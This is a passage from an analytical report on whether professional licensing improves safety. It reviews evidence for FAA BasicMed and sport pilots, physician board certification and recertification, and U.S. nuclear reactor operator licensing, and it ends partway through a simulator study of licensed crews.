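FAA researchers Mills and Greenhaw (2021), in *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 holders of third-class medical certificates from May 2017 to the end of 2019. The BasicMed pilots had 190 accidents, 41 of them fatal. The certificate holders had 486, 95 of them fatal. The researchers divided these counts by three measures of exposure.

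| Measure | BasicMed | Third-class certificate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 records | 6.57 | 4.40 | below 0.01 |
| Accidents per 1,000 person-years | 3.65 | 3.62 | 0.93 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.32 | 7.04 | 0.66 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 records | 1.42 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 person-years | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.46 |

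BasicMed pilots had more accidents per record, and a record is roughly a person, but this doesn't show that they were more dangerous, because the researchers followed them for longer. A person-year is one pilot followed for one year, and the published rates imply an average of 1.8 person-years for each BasicMed record and 1.2 for each third-class record. If both groups had exactly 3.6 accidents per 1,000 person-years, they would have 6.5 and 4.3 accidents per 1,000 records, which is close to what the study found.

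The third-class group also had more records than pilots, because each medical examination counted as a separate record and over 15,000 of the group's pilots had more than one in the period. Dividing by the number of pilots instead of records raises the group's figure from 4.40 to 5.1. The BasicMed group's figure is then about 30 percent higher than the third-class group's, rather than about 50 percent.

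Person-years have a weakness too, since a pilot who never flies adds as many as one who flies every weekend. Flight hours avoid this problem, but they give nearly the same answer here because both groups averaged about 50 hours a year, according to the published rates. Mills and Greenhaw point out that the median flight time reported by BasicMed pilots was 20 percent higher, but a minority of very active third-class pilots probably raised their group's average.

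Anyone comparing robotaxi supervisors will also have to choose whether to count accidents per hour of work or per mile driven. If certified supervisors watch ten cars each and uncertified ones watch five, and every car is equally safe, the certified supervisors will have twice as many accidents per hour of work but the same number per mile driven.

### Nobody measured the flight hours

At an FAA medical examination, pilots state how many hours they have flown in the past six months. Mills and Greenhaw took these figures from each pilot's last two examinations, converted them to a yearly average and multiplied that average by the pilot's time in the study.

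BasicMed pilots no longer have FAA examinations, so their flight-hour figures were old. Half had their last examination at least four years before the study ended. Someone who flew 40 hours a year at 63 may fly only 25 at 67. If BasicMed pilots flew 20 percent fewer hours than the estimate, they had just over nine accidents per 100,000 hours, about 30 percent more than the other group. The estimate could also be too low, because some pilots had let their certificates lapse and may have flown more once BasicMed let them return.

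A later FAA presentation, which Greenhaw also worked on, covered the same years but estimated flight hours differently. In *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) assumed that BasicMed pilots flew as much as active third-class pilots of the same age. BasicMed pilots now looked much safer, with 3.1 mishaps caused by human factors, such as pilot error, per 100,000 hours, compared with 5.2 for the third-class group.

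The presentation also covered a wider group of pilots and counted incidents as well as accidents, so the estimate of flight hours may not explain the whole reversal. But the gap would disappear if BasicMed pilots flew about 40 percent less than the researchers assumed.

### Who chose BasicMed

Pilots chose whether to use BasicMed, so selection effects are likely. In the 2021 study, the median age was 67 for BasicMed pilots and 57 for the third-class group. About 28 percent of the BasicMed pilots had needed a special issuance certificate at their last FAA examination, compared with 10.5 percent of the third-class group. The FAA grants these certificates case by case to pilots with certain medical conditions.

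BasicMed pilots also had the advantage of more experience, with a median of 820 total flight hours against 384 for the third-class group. But 28 percent of their accidents involved homebuilt aircraft, compared with 12 percent of the third-class group's.

Mills and Greenhaw adjusted for age, sex, special issuance, total experience and estimated hours flown during the study, but not for aircraft type. The adjusted odds ratio for having an accident was 1.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.30. For fatal accidents it was 1.05 (0.72 to 1.55).

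It would be easy to pick a favourable number from the results by age. Among pilots in their seventies, those on BasicMed had significantly fewer accidents per person-year (3.75 per 1,000, compared with 5.88). But among pilots in their fifties, those on BasicMed had significantly more fatal accidents per record. The researchers made 36 such comparisons by age and found three statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about two.

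Deaths from illness give a better idea of which pilots switched to BasicMed. Norris, Skaggs and Chidester (2022), in *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots*, followed about 29,000 pilots who joined BasicMed in its first year and a similar number of third-class pilots. After adjustment for age and special issuance, BasicMed pilots were 53 percent more likely to die of medical causes. Their risk of dying from a stroke or heart attack was three times as high, based on 39 deaths among BasicMed pilots and five among third-class pilots.

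That matters because a stroke can disable a pilot in mid-flight, but the likely reason is that people who were already ill chose BasicMed. BasicMed pilots were also twice as likely to die of cancer, and missing an aviation medical can hardly double cancer deaths in less than three years. Norris and colleagues also think their results mostly reflect existing illness, though they suggest that some pilots may have received less care after switching.

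The researchers warn against inferring a higher accident risk from these deaths. In their data, each group had 36 aircraft-related deaths, and after adjustment the BasicMed pilots' risk was about half that of the others. The researchers had no data on flight hours, so this lower risk isn't good evidence that BasicMed is safer either.

If sicker pilots did move to BasicMed, the similar accident rates are somewhat reassuring, because their illnesses should have made the scheme look worse. But their greater flying experience may have hidden part of the harm, since the adjustments may not have fully accounted for it.

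### Why finding no difference does not prove there is none

The confidence interval for BasicMed pilots' odds of any accident runs from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher. For fatal accidents, it runs from 28 percent lower to 55 percent higher. A regulator would probably care a great deal about a 30 percent increase, and the study can't confidently rule out increases much smaller than that.

To show that the lighter requirement is about as safe, researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase in accidents would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. BasicMed would fail this test if the limit were 10 percent, and would pass for all accidents but fail for fatal ones if it were 50 percent. By contrast, the pooled trials of courses for licensed drivers had an interval narrow enough to exclude even modest benefits. An interval's width depends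 mainly on the number of accidents, so researchers can estimate in advance how large a study they need.

Total accidents are also a poor measure of the effect of medical examinations. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas found only two mishaps with medical causes among BasicMed pilots, and 212 caused by human factors. Among third-class pilots, they found 15 and 2,128. If 1 percent of accidents have medical causes and BasicMed doubled the number of those accidents, the total would rise by only 1 percent, which would almost certainly be too small to detect in a study of this size.

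Investigators may overlook some medical causes. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that 5 percent of fatal general aviation accidents in the United States in 2015 were related to health problems that pilots had not reported, and called this estimate probably too low. Even if BasicMed doubled such accidents, the total number of fatal accidents would rise by 5 percent, well within the range that the 2021 study could not rule out.

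The study may also have ended too soon. Half of the BasicMed pilots' accidents happened within 2.9 years of their last FAA examination, which left little time for an undetected illness to develop. The researchers also excluded pilots whose last examination was before May 2012, because their reported flight hours were too old to be reliable. Those pilots had gone the longest without an FAA examination, so any harm from going without one should be greatest in that group.

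Mills and Greenhaw caution that failing to detect a significant difference does not mean that no difference exists. They conclude only that BasicMed does not seem to attract especially accident-prone pilots, and say that even this is not certain.

### Sport pilots had more accidents, but not mainly medical ones

Since 2004, pilots have been able to fly light sport aircraft, a class of small planes, without an FAA medical certificate. *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots* (Norris and Skaggs, 2023) matched 2,585 people who earned a sport pilot licence between 2012 and 2021, and had no higher licence, with private pilots who got their licences in the same month and held a third-class medical certificate.

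By the beginning of 2023, the sport pilots had been in 113 accidents and the private pilots in 40. The sport pilots' estimated risk in the study was 2.9 times the private pilots' (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.2). The sport pilots were older, averaging 48 years to the private pilots' 37, and adjusting for age reduced the estimate to 1.8 times (1.2 to 2.7).

The difference is large, but the medical certificate is only one of several possible explanations. A sport licence requires as little as 20 hours of flight time. Nobody knows how much either group flew, or whether some pilots flew at all after getting their licences. If sport pilots flew 80 percent more, that alone could account for the remaining gap.

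The aircraft may matter even more. Mills and DeJohn (2016), in *Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft*, found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours in light sport aircraft and 12.7 in other general aviation aircraft. This gap is larger than the age-adjusted difference between sport and private pilots. But many of the people flying the light sport aircraft had no medical certificate, which could also explain the gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare pilots with and without certificates in the same kind of aircraft.

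The causes of the accidents suggest that the missing medical examination explains little of sport pilots' higher risk. Sport pilots had 73 more accidents than private pilots, but investigators listed a medical factor in only five of the sport pilots' accidents and two of the private pilots'. After adjustment for age, sport pilots had 1.8 times private pilots' risk of an accident caused by the people involved, and 2.8 times the risk of one caused by the aircraft, which a medical examination would not prevent.

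Comparing the share of accidents that involve a medical problem can also mislead, because that share depends on how many accidents have other causes. Mulvey (2018), in *Aviation accident causes among sport pilots*, found that medical incapacitation played a part in 3.7 percent of sport pilots' accidents and 2.5 percent of private pilots', a difference that was not statistically significant. If less training or worse aircraft give sport pilots more accidents of other kinds, their medical share falls even if just as many of them fall ill in the air.

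The same pattern holds for fatal accidents in the 2023 study. Of the private pilots' accidents, 28 percent were fatal, compared with 19 percent of the sport pilots', but the sport pilots had more fatal accidents in total, 21 compared with 11.

### The report to Congress and later data

The law that created BasicMed also required a report on its effects, which the FAA sent to Congress in March 2023. As Blank (2023) reports in *FAA Basic Med Report To Congress*, the agency found no difference in accident risk between BasicMed and third-class pilots. It judged that the scheme "did not significantly impact aviation safety", but said it needed several more years of data to validate this. The report covered flying only up to the end of 2019, the same period as the 2021 study, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

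In *FAA report validates BasicMed safety*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which supports BasicMed, was less cautious, presenting the failure to find a difference as proof that the scheme is safe.

Even with an equal accident rate per hour, BasicMed could increase the number of accidents by allowing more flying. According to Blank, it opened more aircraft to over 18,000 pilots who had not held a medical certificate in the previous six months. At the 2021 study's rate per person-year, that many pilots would have about 66 accidents a year, 14 of them fatal. BasicMed probably added fewer than that, because some of these pilots would otherwise have renewed their certificates or flown light sport aircraft. The driving courses that led teenagers to get licences earlier had a similar effect.

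More recently, Flying's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023* reports that both the overall and the fatal accident rate fell that year. These national rates do not isolate BasicMed because they combine pilots with and without medical certificates. According to AOPA, the overall rate has also been falling since the 1990s, long before BasicMed.

Congress has since expanded BasicMed. FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024) raised the maximum takeoff weight from 6,000 to 12,500 pounds and the passenger limit from five to six. The accident studies from 2017 to 2019 do not cover these heavier aircraft, and no comparison of BasicMed and third-class pilots using later accidents appears to be public.

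The FAA could make the next comparison much better by asking BasicMed pilots how many hours they have flown. Adding the question would take little effort, because every BasicMed pilot has to take the online course every two years, and the course already sends information to the agency.

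## Physicians: board certification and repeat examinations

American physicians who hold a specialty certificate or scored well on their exams tend to have slightly lower patient death rates than their colleagues. It is much less clear that certification causes the difference. When one specialty board required newer members to recertify but exempted older ones, the two groups' patients were hospitalized for preventable problems at almost the same rate.

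### The licence, the certificate and recertification

Every American physician needs a state licence, which requires a medical degree and a pass in a national exam. Most take the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), but graduates of osteopathic medical schools, a separate branch of American medical training, can take their own exam instead. The licence covers medicine in general, and a physician who wants recognition in a specialty can then apply to that specialty's board. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), for instance, certifies internists, who treat adults, mostly without surgery. Its candidates must hold a licence, complete accredited training and pass another exam.

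The law does not require board certification, but many physicians have little choice but to get it. *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, an article critical of the boards, reports that more and more hospitals have demanded an up-to-date certificate from their doctors.

ABIM's certificates lasted for life until 1990, when the board limited new ones to 10 years. Holders then have to recertify, which the boards call "maintenance of certification". According to *Maintenance of Certification* (Kempen, 2013), the boards' umbrella organisation imposed the 10-year limit on all 24 specialties in 2000, over the objections of several. Internists can now take an exam every 10 years or answer up to 30 open-book questions each quarter and pass or fail after five years. They also have to earn points through courses and similar activities.

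### Heart patients of certified and uncertified doctors

*Physician board certification and the care and outcomes of elderly patients* (Chen, Rathore and colleagues, 2006) studied 101,251 heart attack patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Certified doctors gave recommended drugs somewhat more often. Among internists' patients, for example, 53.7 percent of those with a certified doctor got aspirin on admission, compared with 49.6 percent of the others. But after adjustment, certification made no difference to deaths within 30 days.

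In *Associations between initial American Board of Internal Medicine certification*, Norcini, Weng and colleagues (2022) examined 184,115 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania from 2012 to 2017. Of the patients whose internist had ever been certified, 2.6 percent died in hospital, compared with 3.4 percent of those whose internist had never been certified. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.835 (confidence interval 0.756 to 0.922), or about five fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

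The two results conflict less than they seem to. Norcini and colleagues cite a trial in which aspirin cut heart attack deaths by 23 percent. At that rate, the extra aspirin that the certified internists in Chen's study gave on admission would have reduced deaths by only about 1 percent, which is probably too small an effect to detect even among 100,000 patients. The 16 percent reduction in Pennsylvania looks surprisingly large, because a small gap in prescribing could not produce it. Certified doctors may also diagnose better or call a specialist sooner.

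Differences between hospitals probably don't explain the result. In Pennsylvania, the certified internists worked less often in rural hospitals and more often in ones that treated many heart patients, but when the researchers compared only doctors within the same hospital, the odds ratio was almost unchanged at 0.826.

Case mix, meaning how ill each doctor's patients are, is harder to account for. The Pennsylvania records listed patients' other illnesses but not how well their hearts were pumping. In a Japanese study, *Impact of medical oncologist certification on survival outcomes in metastatic colorectal cancer*, both certified and uncertified doctors gave standard treatment to about 97 percent of patients. Yet among 358 patients with advanced bowel cancer, those with a certified doctor typically lived about six months longer. Certified doctors may have handled side effects better, but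 they may also have had healthier patients or worked in better hospitals.

How often physicians perform a procedure can also confound the comparison. The American College of Cardiology's *Are There Differences in PCI Outcomes Between Certified and Non-Certified Physicians?* (2015) describes a study of 510,708 patients who had a blocked heart artery opened. About 78 percent of the certified cardiologists had done at least 50 of these procedures, compared with 56 percent of the uncertified ones. Uncertified cardiologists' patients were more likely to die or need emergency bypass surgery, but about equally likely to bleed or suffer damage to a blood vessel. If certified cardiologists had better technique, I would expect their patients to have less bleeding and blood vessel damage too.

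Finally, certified doctors may simply have been more able to begin with, the same selection effect as among the invented drone operators.

### Surgeons in Japan

Japan's society for liver and pancreas surgeons has certified experts since 2008. Pass rates on the exam ranged from 37 to 53 percent between 2021 and 2023. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* (Anazawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) covers 78,972 operations to remove the head of the pancreas. The death rate after surgery fell from 2.6 percent in 2014 to 1.9 percent in 2020. The table gives the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risks, with the uncertified group in 2014 set at 1.

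| Who operated, or where | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified surgeons | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Certified surgeons | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Uncertified hospitals | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Certified hospitals, 30 to 49 advanced operations a year | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Certified hospitals, 50 or more | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The odds fell by about a third for both certified and uncertified surgeons. A certificate cannot directly improve the work of surgeons who don't have it, so something else was probably making the operation safer. Certified surgeons may have taught their colleagues, but techniques and aftercare were also improving.

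Anazawa and colleagues conclude that certification and a national database of operations reduced deaths. Their data cannot show this, because certification began six years before the first operation they analysed and nearly all hospitals were in the database. They acknowledge that an observational study like theirs can't establish the cause or separate the effects of the two programmes.

Certified surgeons had better results throughout, and the study may understate their advantage. The researchers adjusted for blood loss and operating time, which a more skilful surgeon may be able to reduce, so the adjustment may remove part of the benefit of skill from the estimate.

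The gap between hospitals was larger than the gap between surgeons. Almost all of the improvement was in in-hospital deaths more than 30 days after surgery. These fell from 156 in 2014 to 84 in 2020, whereas deaths within 30 days rose from 111 to 138 as the number of operations grew. This suggests that hospitals got better at treating complications, which takes a whole team.

*Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* (Kakeji, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for removal of the oesophagus. Death rates were 1.7 percent for patients of certified surgeons and 2.2 percent for patients of other surgeons, but 1.6 percent in certified hospitals and 2.8 percent elsewhere. In hospitals that did many of these operations, death rates were almost the same for patients of surgeons who did few (1.9 percent) and surgeons who did many (1.8 percent).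 In hospitals that did few, the death rate was 4.8 percent.

### How much depends on the doctor

In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) attributed 5 percent of the variation in mortality to doctors and 12 percent to hospitals. They used records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with one of five serious conditions, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals.

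Their model works with the logarithm of each patient's odds of dying. On that scale, the variance was 0.19 between doctors and 0.48 between hospitals. The model fixes the variance between individual patients at π²/3, or about 3.29. The doctors' share is therefore

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29) ≈ 5 percent.

Certifying doctors could in theory prevent more than one death in 20, because a share of variation is not a share of deaths. A variance of 0.19 means that the patients of a doctor one standard deviation worse than average have about 1.5 times the usual odds of dying. If a perfect test identified the tenth of doctors with the highest underlying death rates, and doctors like the other nine-tenths took over their patients, deaths would fall by about 11 percent. This assumes that doctors' results follow a bell curve on the model's scale and that all doctors treat the same number of patients.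 Replacing the worst tenth of hospitals in the same way would cut deaths by about 20 percent.

Real exams are far from perfect tests. Abulela and colleagues found that a licensing score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). If examiners excluded the lowest-scoring tenth of these doctors and the others took over their patients, deaths would fall by only about 1.2 percent, or roughly 50 of the 4,021 in the data, even if the whole association were causal. Scores account for only about 2 percent of the variance between doctors.

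The 11 percent is probably too high even for a perfect test, because some of the variation between doctors may come from unrecorded differences in how ill their patients were. But neither figure limits what certification could achieve by teaching. If every doctor made the same fatal mistake, differences between doctors would account for none of the variation, yet a course that corrected the mistake could save many lives. Midwives before licensing were probably closer to that situation, since many had never learned basic hygiene.

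The study also can't show what would happen without a licensing exam, because everyone in the data had passed it. The researchers note that the absence of the weakest candidates probably makes the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is.

The model also can't fully separate the doctor's effect from the hospital's. If good doctors gather in the same hospitals, the model attributes part of their skill to the hospital. The effect of one can also depend on the other. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), a study of 1,301 internists, found that better-organised practices gave better care only if the doctor had scored well on the recertification exam.

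Changing how hospitals work can have a large effect. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports that after the body that accredits American hospitals introduced standard performance measures in 2002, the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 percent within two years. The gains came in the hospitals that had started out worst. Regression to the mean and a general rise in aspirin use may explain some of this. Still, the increase is much larger than the four-point gap between certified and uncertified internists in Chen's study.

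A regulator could estimate the same split for robotaxi supervisors by comparing supervisors within each company and then comparing the companies. If most of the variation lay between companies, inspecting the companies might prevent more accidents than testing supervisors.

### A score that came after the patients

ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who had begun its quarterly assessment. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The doctors had treated these patients in the two years before starting the assessment, so it cannot have improved that care. The result is evidence that the questions can identify better doctors, which supports using them for screening, but it is not evidence that answering them improves doctors.

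### Doctors certified just before and after 1990

The exemption for older certificate holders created a natural experiment, because only doctors who first certified after the 1990 cut-off had to recertify. Those certified shortly before it should otherwise be much like those certified shortly after, since when doctors first certify depends mostly on when they finish training.

In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to. They measured hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. They had data from before and after 2001, so they could use difference-in-differences.

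| Year of first certification | Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | The same, 2002–2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (had to recertify) | 37.9 | 61.8 | +23.9 |
| 1989 (exempt) | 37.0 | 61.4 | +24.4 |

Admissions rose steeply in both groups, presumably because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the rise differed between the groups by 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). A difference at either end of that interval would be about 3 percent of the later admission rate, so the study makes a large effect on these admissions unlikely.

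Some doctors who had to recertify did not, which dilutes the estimate, as in the skid training trial. The dilution was probably modest, though. Buscemi and colleagues report that 79 percent of doctors who certified between 1990 and 1997 had taken part in recertification, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those with lifetime certificates.

The result for costs was more favourable. Annual spending per patient rose by $167 less in the group that had to recertify, a saving of about 2.5 percent (confidence interval $63.50 to $270.50). Better-informed doctors may order fewer unnecessary tests, but the spending figures do not show whether patients were healthier. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the study, gives the researchers' view that the results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality.

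Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, used the same cut-off at four medical centres for military veterans. They found no significant difference between 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with unlimited ones on any of 10 measures of care, such as blood pressure control.

This is weaker evidence than Gray's. With so few doctors, some estimates were very imprecise. For example, the odds that a patient got aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 42 percent lower to 68 percent higher with a doctor who had a time-limited certificate. The study also covered only one year and was not limited to doctors certified close to 1990. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but every doctor with a lifetime certificate had certified earlier than every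 doctor without one, so the adjustment depends on an assumption about how care changes as doctors get older.

Newer studies report more favorable results for recertification, but they mostly compare doctors who kept their certificates with doctors who let them lapse. In Norcini's Pennsylvania data, patients whose doctors had kept their certificates had about 20 percent lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.804, confidence interval 0.697 to 0.926). Doctors may let a certificate lapse because they failed the exam, are ill or plan to retire, and any of these could be associated with worse care.

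Before adjustment, 3.4 percent of the lapsed doctors' patients died, the same as for doctors who had never been certified. All the lapsed doctors had once passed the exam, so I suspect a selection effect. Their knowledge may have faded, or whatever led them to drop the certificate may also have affected their patients.

No one appears to have published a cut-off study of patient deaths or of the quarterly assessment. A study using this exemption would have to be done soon, because doctors certified in 1989 are now reaching retirement.

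### The boards and their critics

Recertification takes a lot of doctors' time. The Hospitalist (2015) reported that ABIM's programme would cost an estimated $5.7 billion in fees and physicians' time over a decade. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program*, the source of the estimate, called for a rigorous evaluation of whether the programme improves care. Nearly 23,000 physicians signed a petition against changes ABIM made in 2014.

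ABIM's president, Richard Baron, replied that another study had found Medicare savings 30 times as large as those costs. He was referring to the $167 saving in Gray's study. His point about money is fair, but the same study found no reduction in preventable admissions.

Some board leaders did not seem convinced that they needed to recertify. According to Buscemi and colleagues, only six of the 26 ABIM board members who held lifetime certificates in June 2012 had recertified voluntarily.

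Much of the favourable research comes from the organisations that run the exams. Three of the five researchers on the 2022 Pennsylvania study worked for ABIM, as does Gray. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which is responsible for the USMLE, did the analysis of licensing scores. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Gray's team did publish a finding that was awkward for ABIM. The publicity is a bigger problem. ABIM's *Hospitalized heart attack and heart failure patients die less frequently* says that the Pennsylvania study cannot establish causality, then continues under the heading "Board Certified Doctors Make a Difference".

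The critics have interests of their own, since the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS) offers a competing certificate. NBPAS's *MOC Journal Club* (2018) grants that recertification makes intuitive sense but argues that the evidence for it lags well behind. Paul Teirstein, a cardiologist who helped found NBPAS, went further in a comment on the study by Hayes and colleagues. He treated it as support for the view that recertification has "no impact on patient care quality", which a study of 105 doctors can't establish.

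Both sides also cite evidence about first-time certification as if it concerned recertification. Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, write that 16 of 33 studies linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no link, and three found worse outcomes. The count appears to come from a 2002 review of initial certification, published before most doctors with 10-year certificates had recertified.

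Outside researchers could settle more questions about certification if they could link exam results to patients' records themselves, but the examining bodies control the scores. A regulator that creates a certificate for AI supervisors could require the examiners to share results with independent researchers from the start, including those of candidates who fail.

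## Nuclear reactor operators: licensing with no unlicensed comparison

Everyone who runs the controls of an American nuclear power reactor needs a federal licence, so researchers have no unlicensed operators to compare them with. Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether the licence prevents any. The most useful evidence comes from simulators, where licensed crews have differed widely in how they handled the same emergency.

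### What the licence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator for a particular plant. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes the steps as they stood in 2013. Candidates took a 50-question test on reactor theory and machinery early in their training. Later they took a 75-question test on their own plant, did a walk-through of it, and handled events on its simulator. Senior operators, who direct the others, answered 25 more questions and took a harder operating test. The NRC has since merged the early test into the plant exam, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

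Plants can write the exams, subject to the regulator's approval, and grade the written part. But the NRC (1998) kept its own examiners as graders of the walk-through and the simulator test, because those parts best show whether a candidate can do the job. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) sets out the national standards that all plants follow. Because the standards are the same everywhere, researchers can't compare strict states with lenient ones, as they did for midwives.

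Operators must keep requalifying for as long as they hold the licence. The federal regulation, as published by FindLaw, requires a training programme lasting no more than 24 months, a written exam and an annual operating test. Operators are therefore tested far more often than internists, who sit an exam every ten years.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and a light in the control room made it seem closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

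The operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident all held licences. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that equipment failures began the accident and that operators' mistakes turned a minor incident into a serious one. It called their training "deficient".

The inquiry put only part of the blame on the operators. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed eight investigations, most of which similarly attributed the accident to a combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The NRC had known about many of these problems for some time. The accident is good evidence that the licence of the 1970s did not ensure that operators could handle a confusing emergency, but it doesn't show how unlicensed operators would have done.

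The NRC then toughened the licensing exams, gave simulators a bigger role in training and testing, and put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. Plants reviewed the layout of their control rooms and rewrote their emergency procedures. The industry also set up its own body to inspect plants and, later, to accredit their training. These changes came close together, so if reactors became safer afterwards, any of them could be the reason.

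### Why accident records cannot settle the question

Suppose each of 95 American reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage every year, and better operator licensing would halve that chance. Over 40 years, the reactors would have an expected 0.38 accidents without the better licensing and 0.19 with it. The chance of seeing no accidents would be about 68 percent without it and 83 percent with it. Forty years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the licensing worked.

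Less serious outcomes hardly vary either. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says 90 of the 95 reactors the NRC assessed were in the top performance category for 2025, and the other five were in the second. The NRC also found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 was serious enough to count as an "abnormal occurrence" under its criteria.

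### Near misses are mostly about equipment

Because accidents are rare, the regulator also counts precursors, which are events or faults that could have led to one. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks them by calculating how likely core damage was, given what had gone wrong. An equipment fault counts if it raised that probability by at least one in a million.

Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. There was no significant trend within that decade (p = 0.6). Hunter takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight and licensing remain effective, but the trend would also be flat if operator licensing contributed nothing.

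Most precursors also have little to do with operators' skill. Six of the ten in 2024 involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their ventilation, and a single faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant counted twice because two reactors relied on it. Even a perfect licensing system would therefore prevent few of them. With 74 precursors a decade, the number would have to fall by roughly 40 percent from one decade to the next for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

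The count can also miss operator errors. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant mistakenly closed a valve, disabling one of two cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The NRC judged the risk to be very low, so the mistake does not appear among the precursors.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns happen more often than precursors, but they are a similarly weak measure of operator performance. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valves controlling water flow to the steam generators then switched to manual. Pressure in the reactor dropped far enough to trigger an emergency signal before the operators reduced the flow. A count of shutdowns would include the transformer failure but would not measure how well the operators responded.

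### Fourteen licensed crews, the same emergencies

A simulator can give many crews the same emergency, even one that almost never happens. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports on 14 licensed crews from one European plant who faced simulated emergencies at a laboratory in Halden, Norway, in 2006. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make a particular error. The main aim was to check such estimates, but the results also show how much licensed crews differ.

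Each crew faced a normal and a harder version of two emergencies. In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, where the reactor's water heats a separate supply to make steam. Radioactive water leaked into the steam side, and the crew had to find the damaged generator and close it off. In the harder version, a steam pipe had also broken, and the radiation readings that usually reveal the leak were missing.

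In the other emergency, the steam generators lose their water supply and can no longer carry heat away from the reactor. Before they boil dry, the crew should start "bleed and feed", letting hot water out of the reactor through relief valves while pumping cold water in. In the harder version, two of the three water-level gauges read too high.

| Task | Crews that missed the limit, normal version | Crews that missed the limit, harder version |
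|---|---|---|
| Find and close off the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The last row has only 10 crews because of problems with the simulator.

Every crew eventually closed off the leaking generator, even those that missed the time limit. All seven crews that started bleed and feed late did so before the estimated start of core damage, although one had only a minute to spare. The researchers had deliberately set some limits more strictly than a plant's own risk studies would. A slightly different limit could also change the results a good deal, because in the normal version of the tube leak, four crews besides the one that missed the limit finished with less than two minutes left.

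The table does not give reliable failure rates for real control rooms. With 14 crews, 7 failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. The crews were also smaller than usual, and they used computer screens instead of the panels at their own plants.

Misleading instruments seem to explain the pattern better than lack of practice does. The crews trained for tube leaks twice a year and for bleed and feed only once every six years. Yet half of them missed the limit on the leak when the readings were confusing, and none missed it on bleed and feed when the gauges worked.

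### The same licence with a different display

One part of the experiment closely resembled Three Mile Island. During the harder tube leak, a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had closed it. The display wrongly showed the valve as closed for seven crews and as open for the other seven. The crews had five minutes to shut a backup valve.

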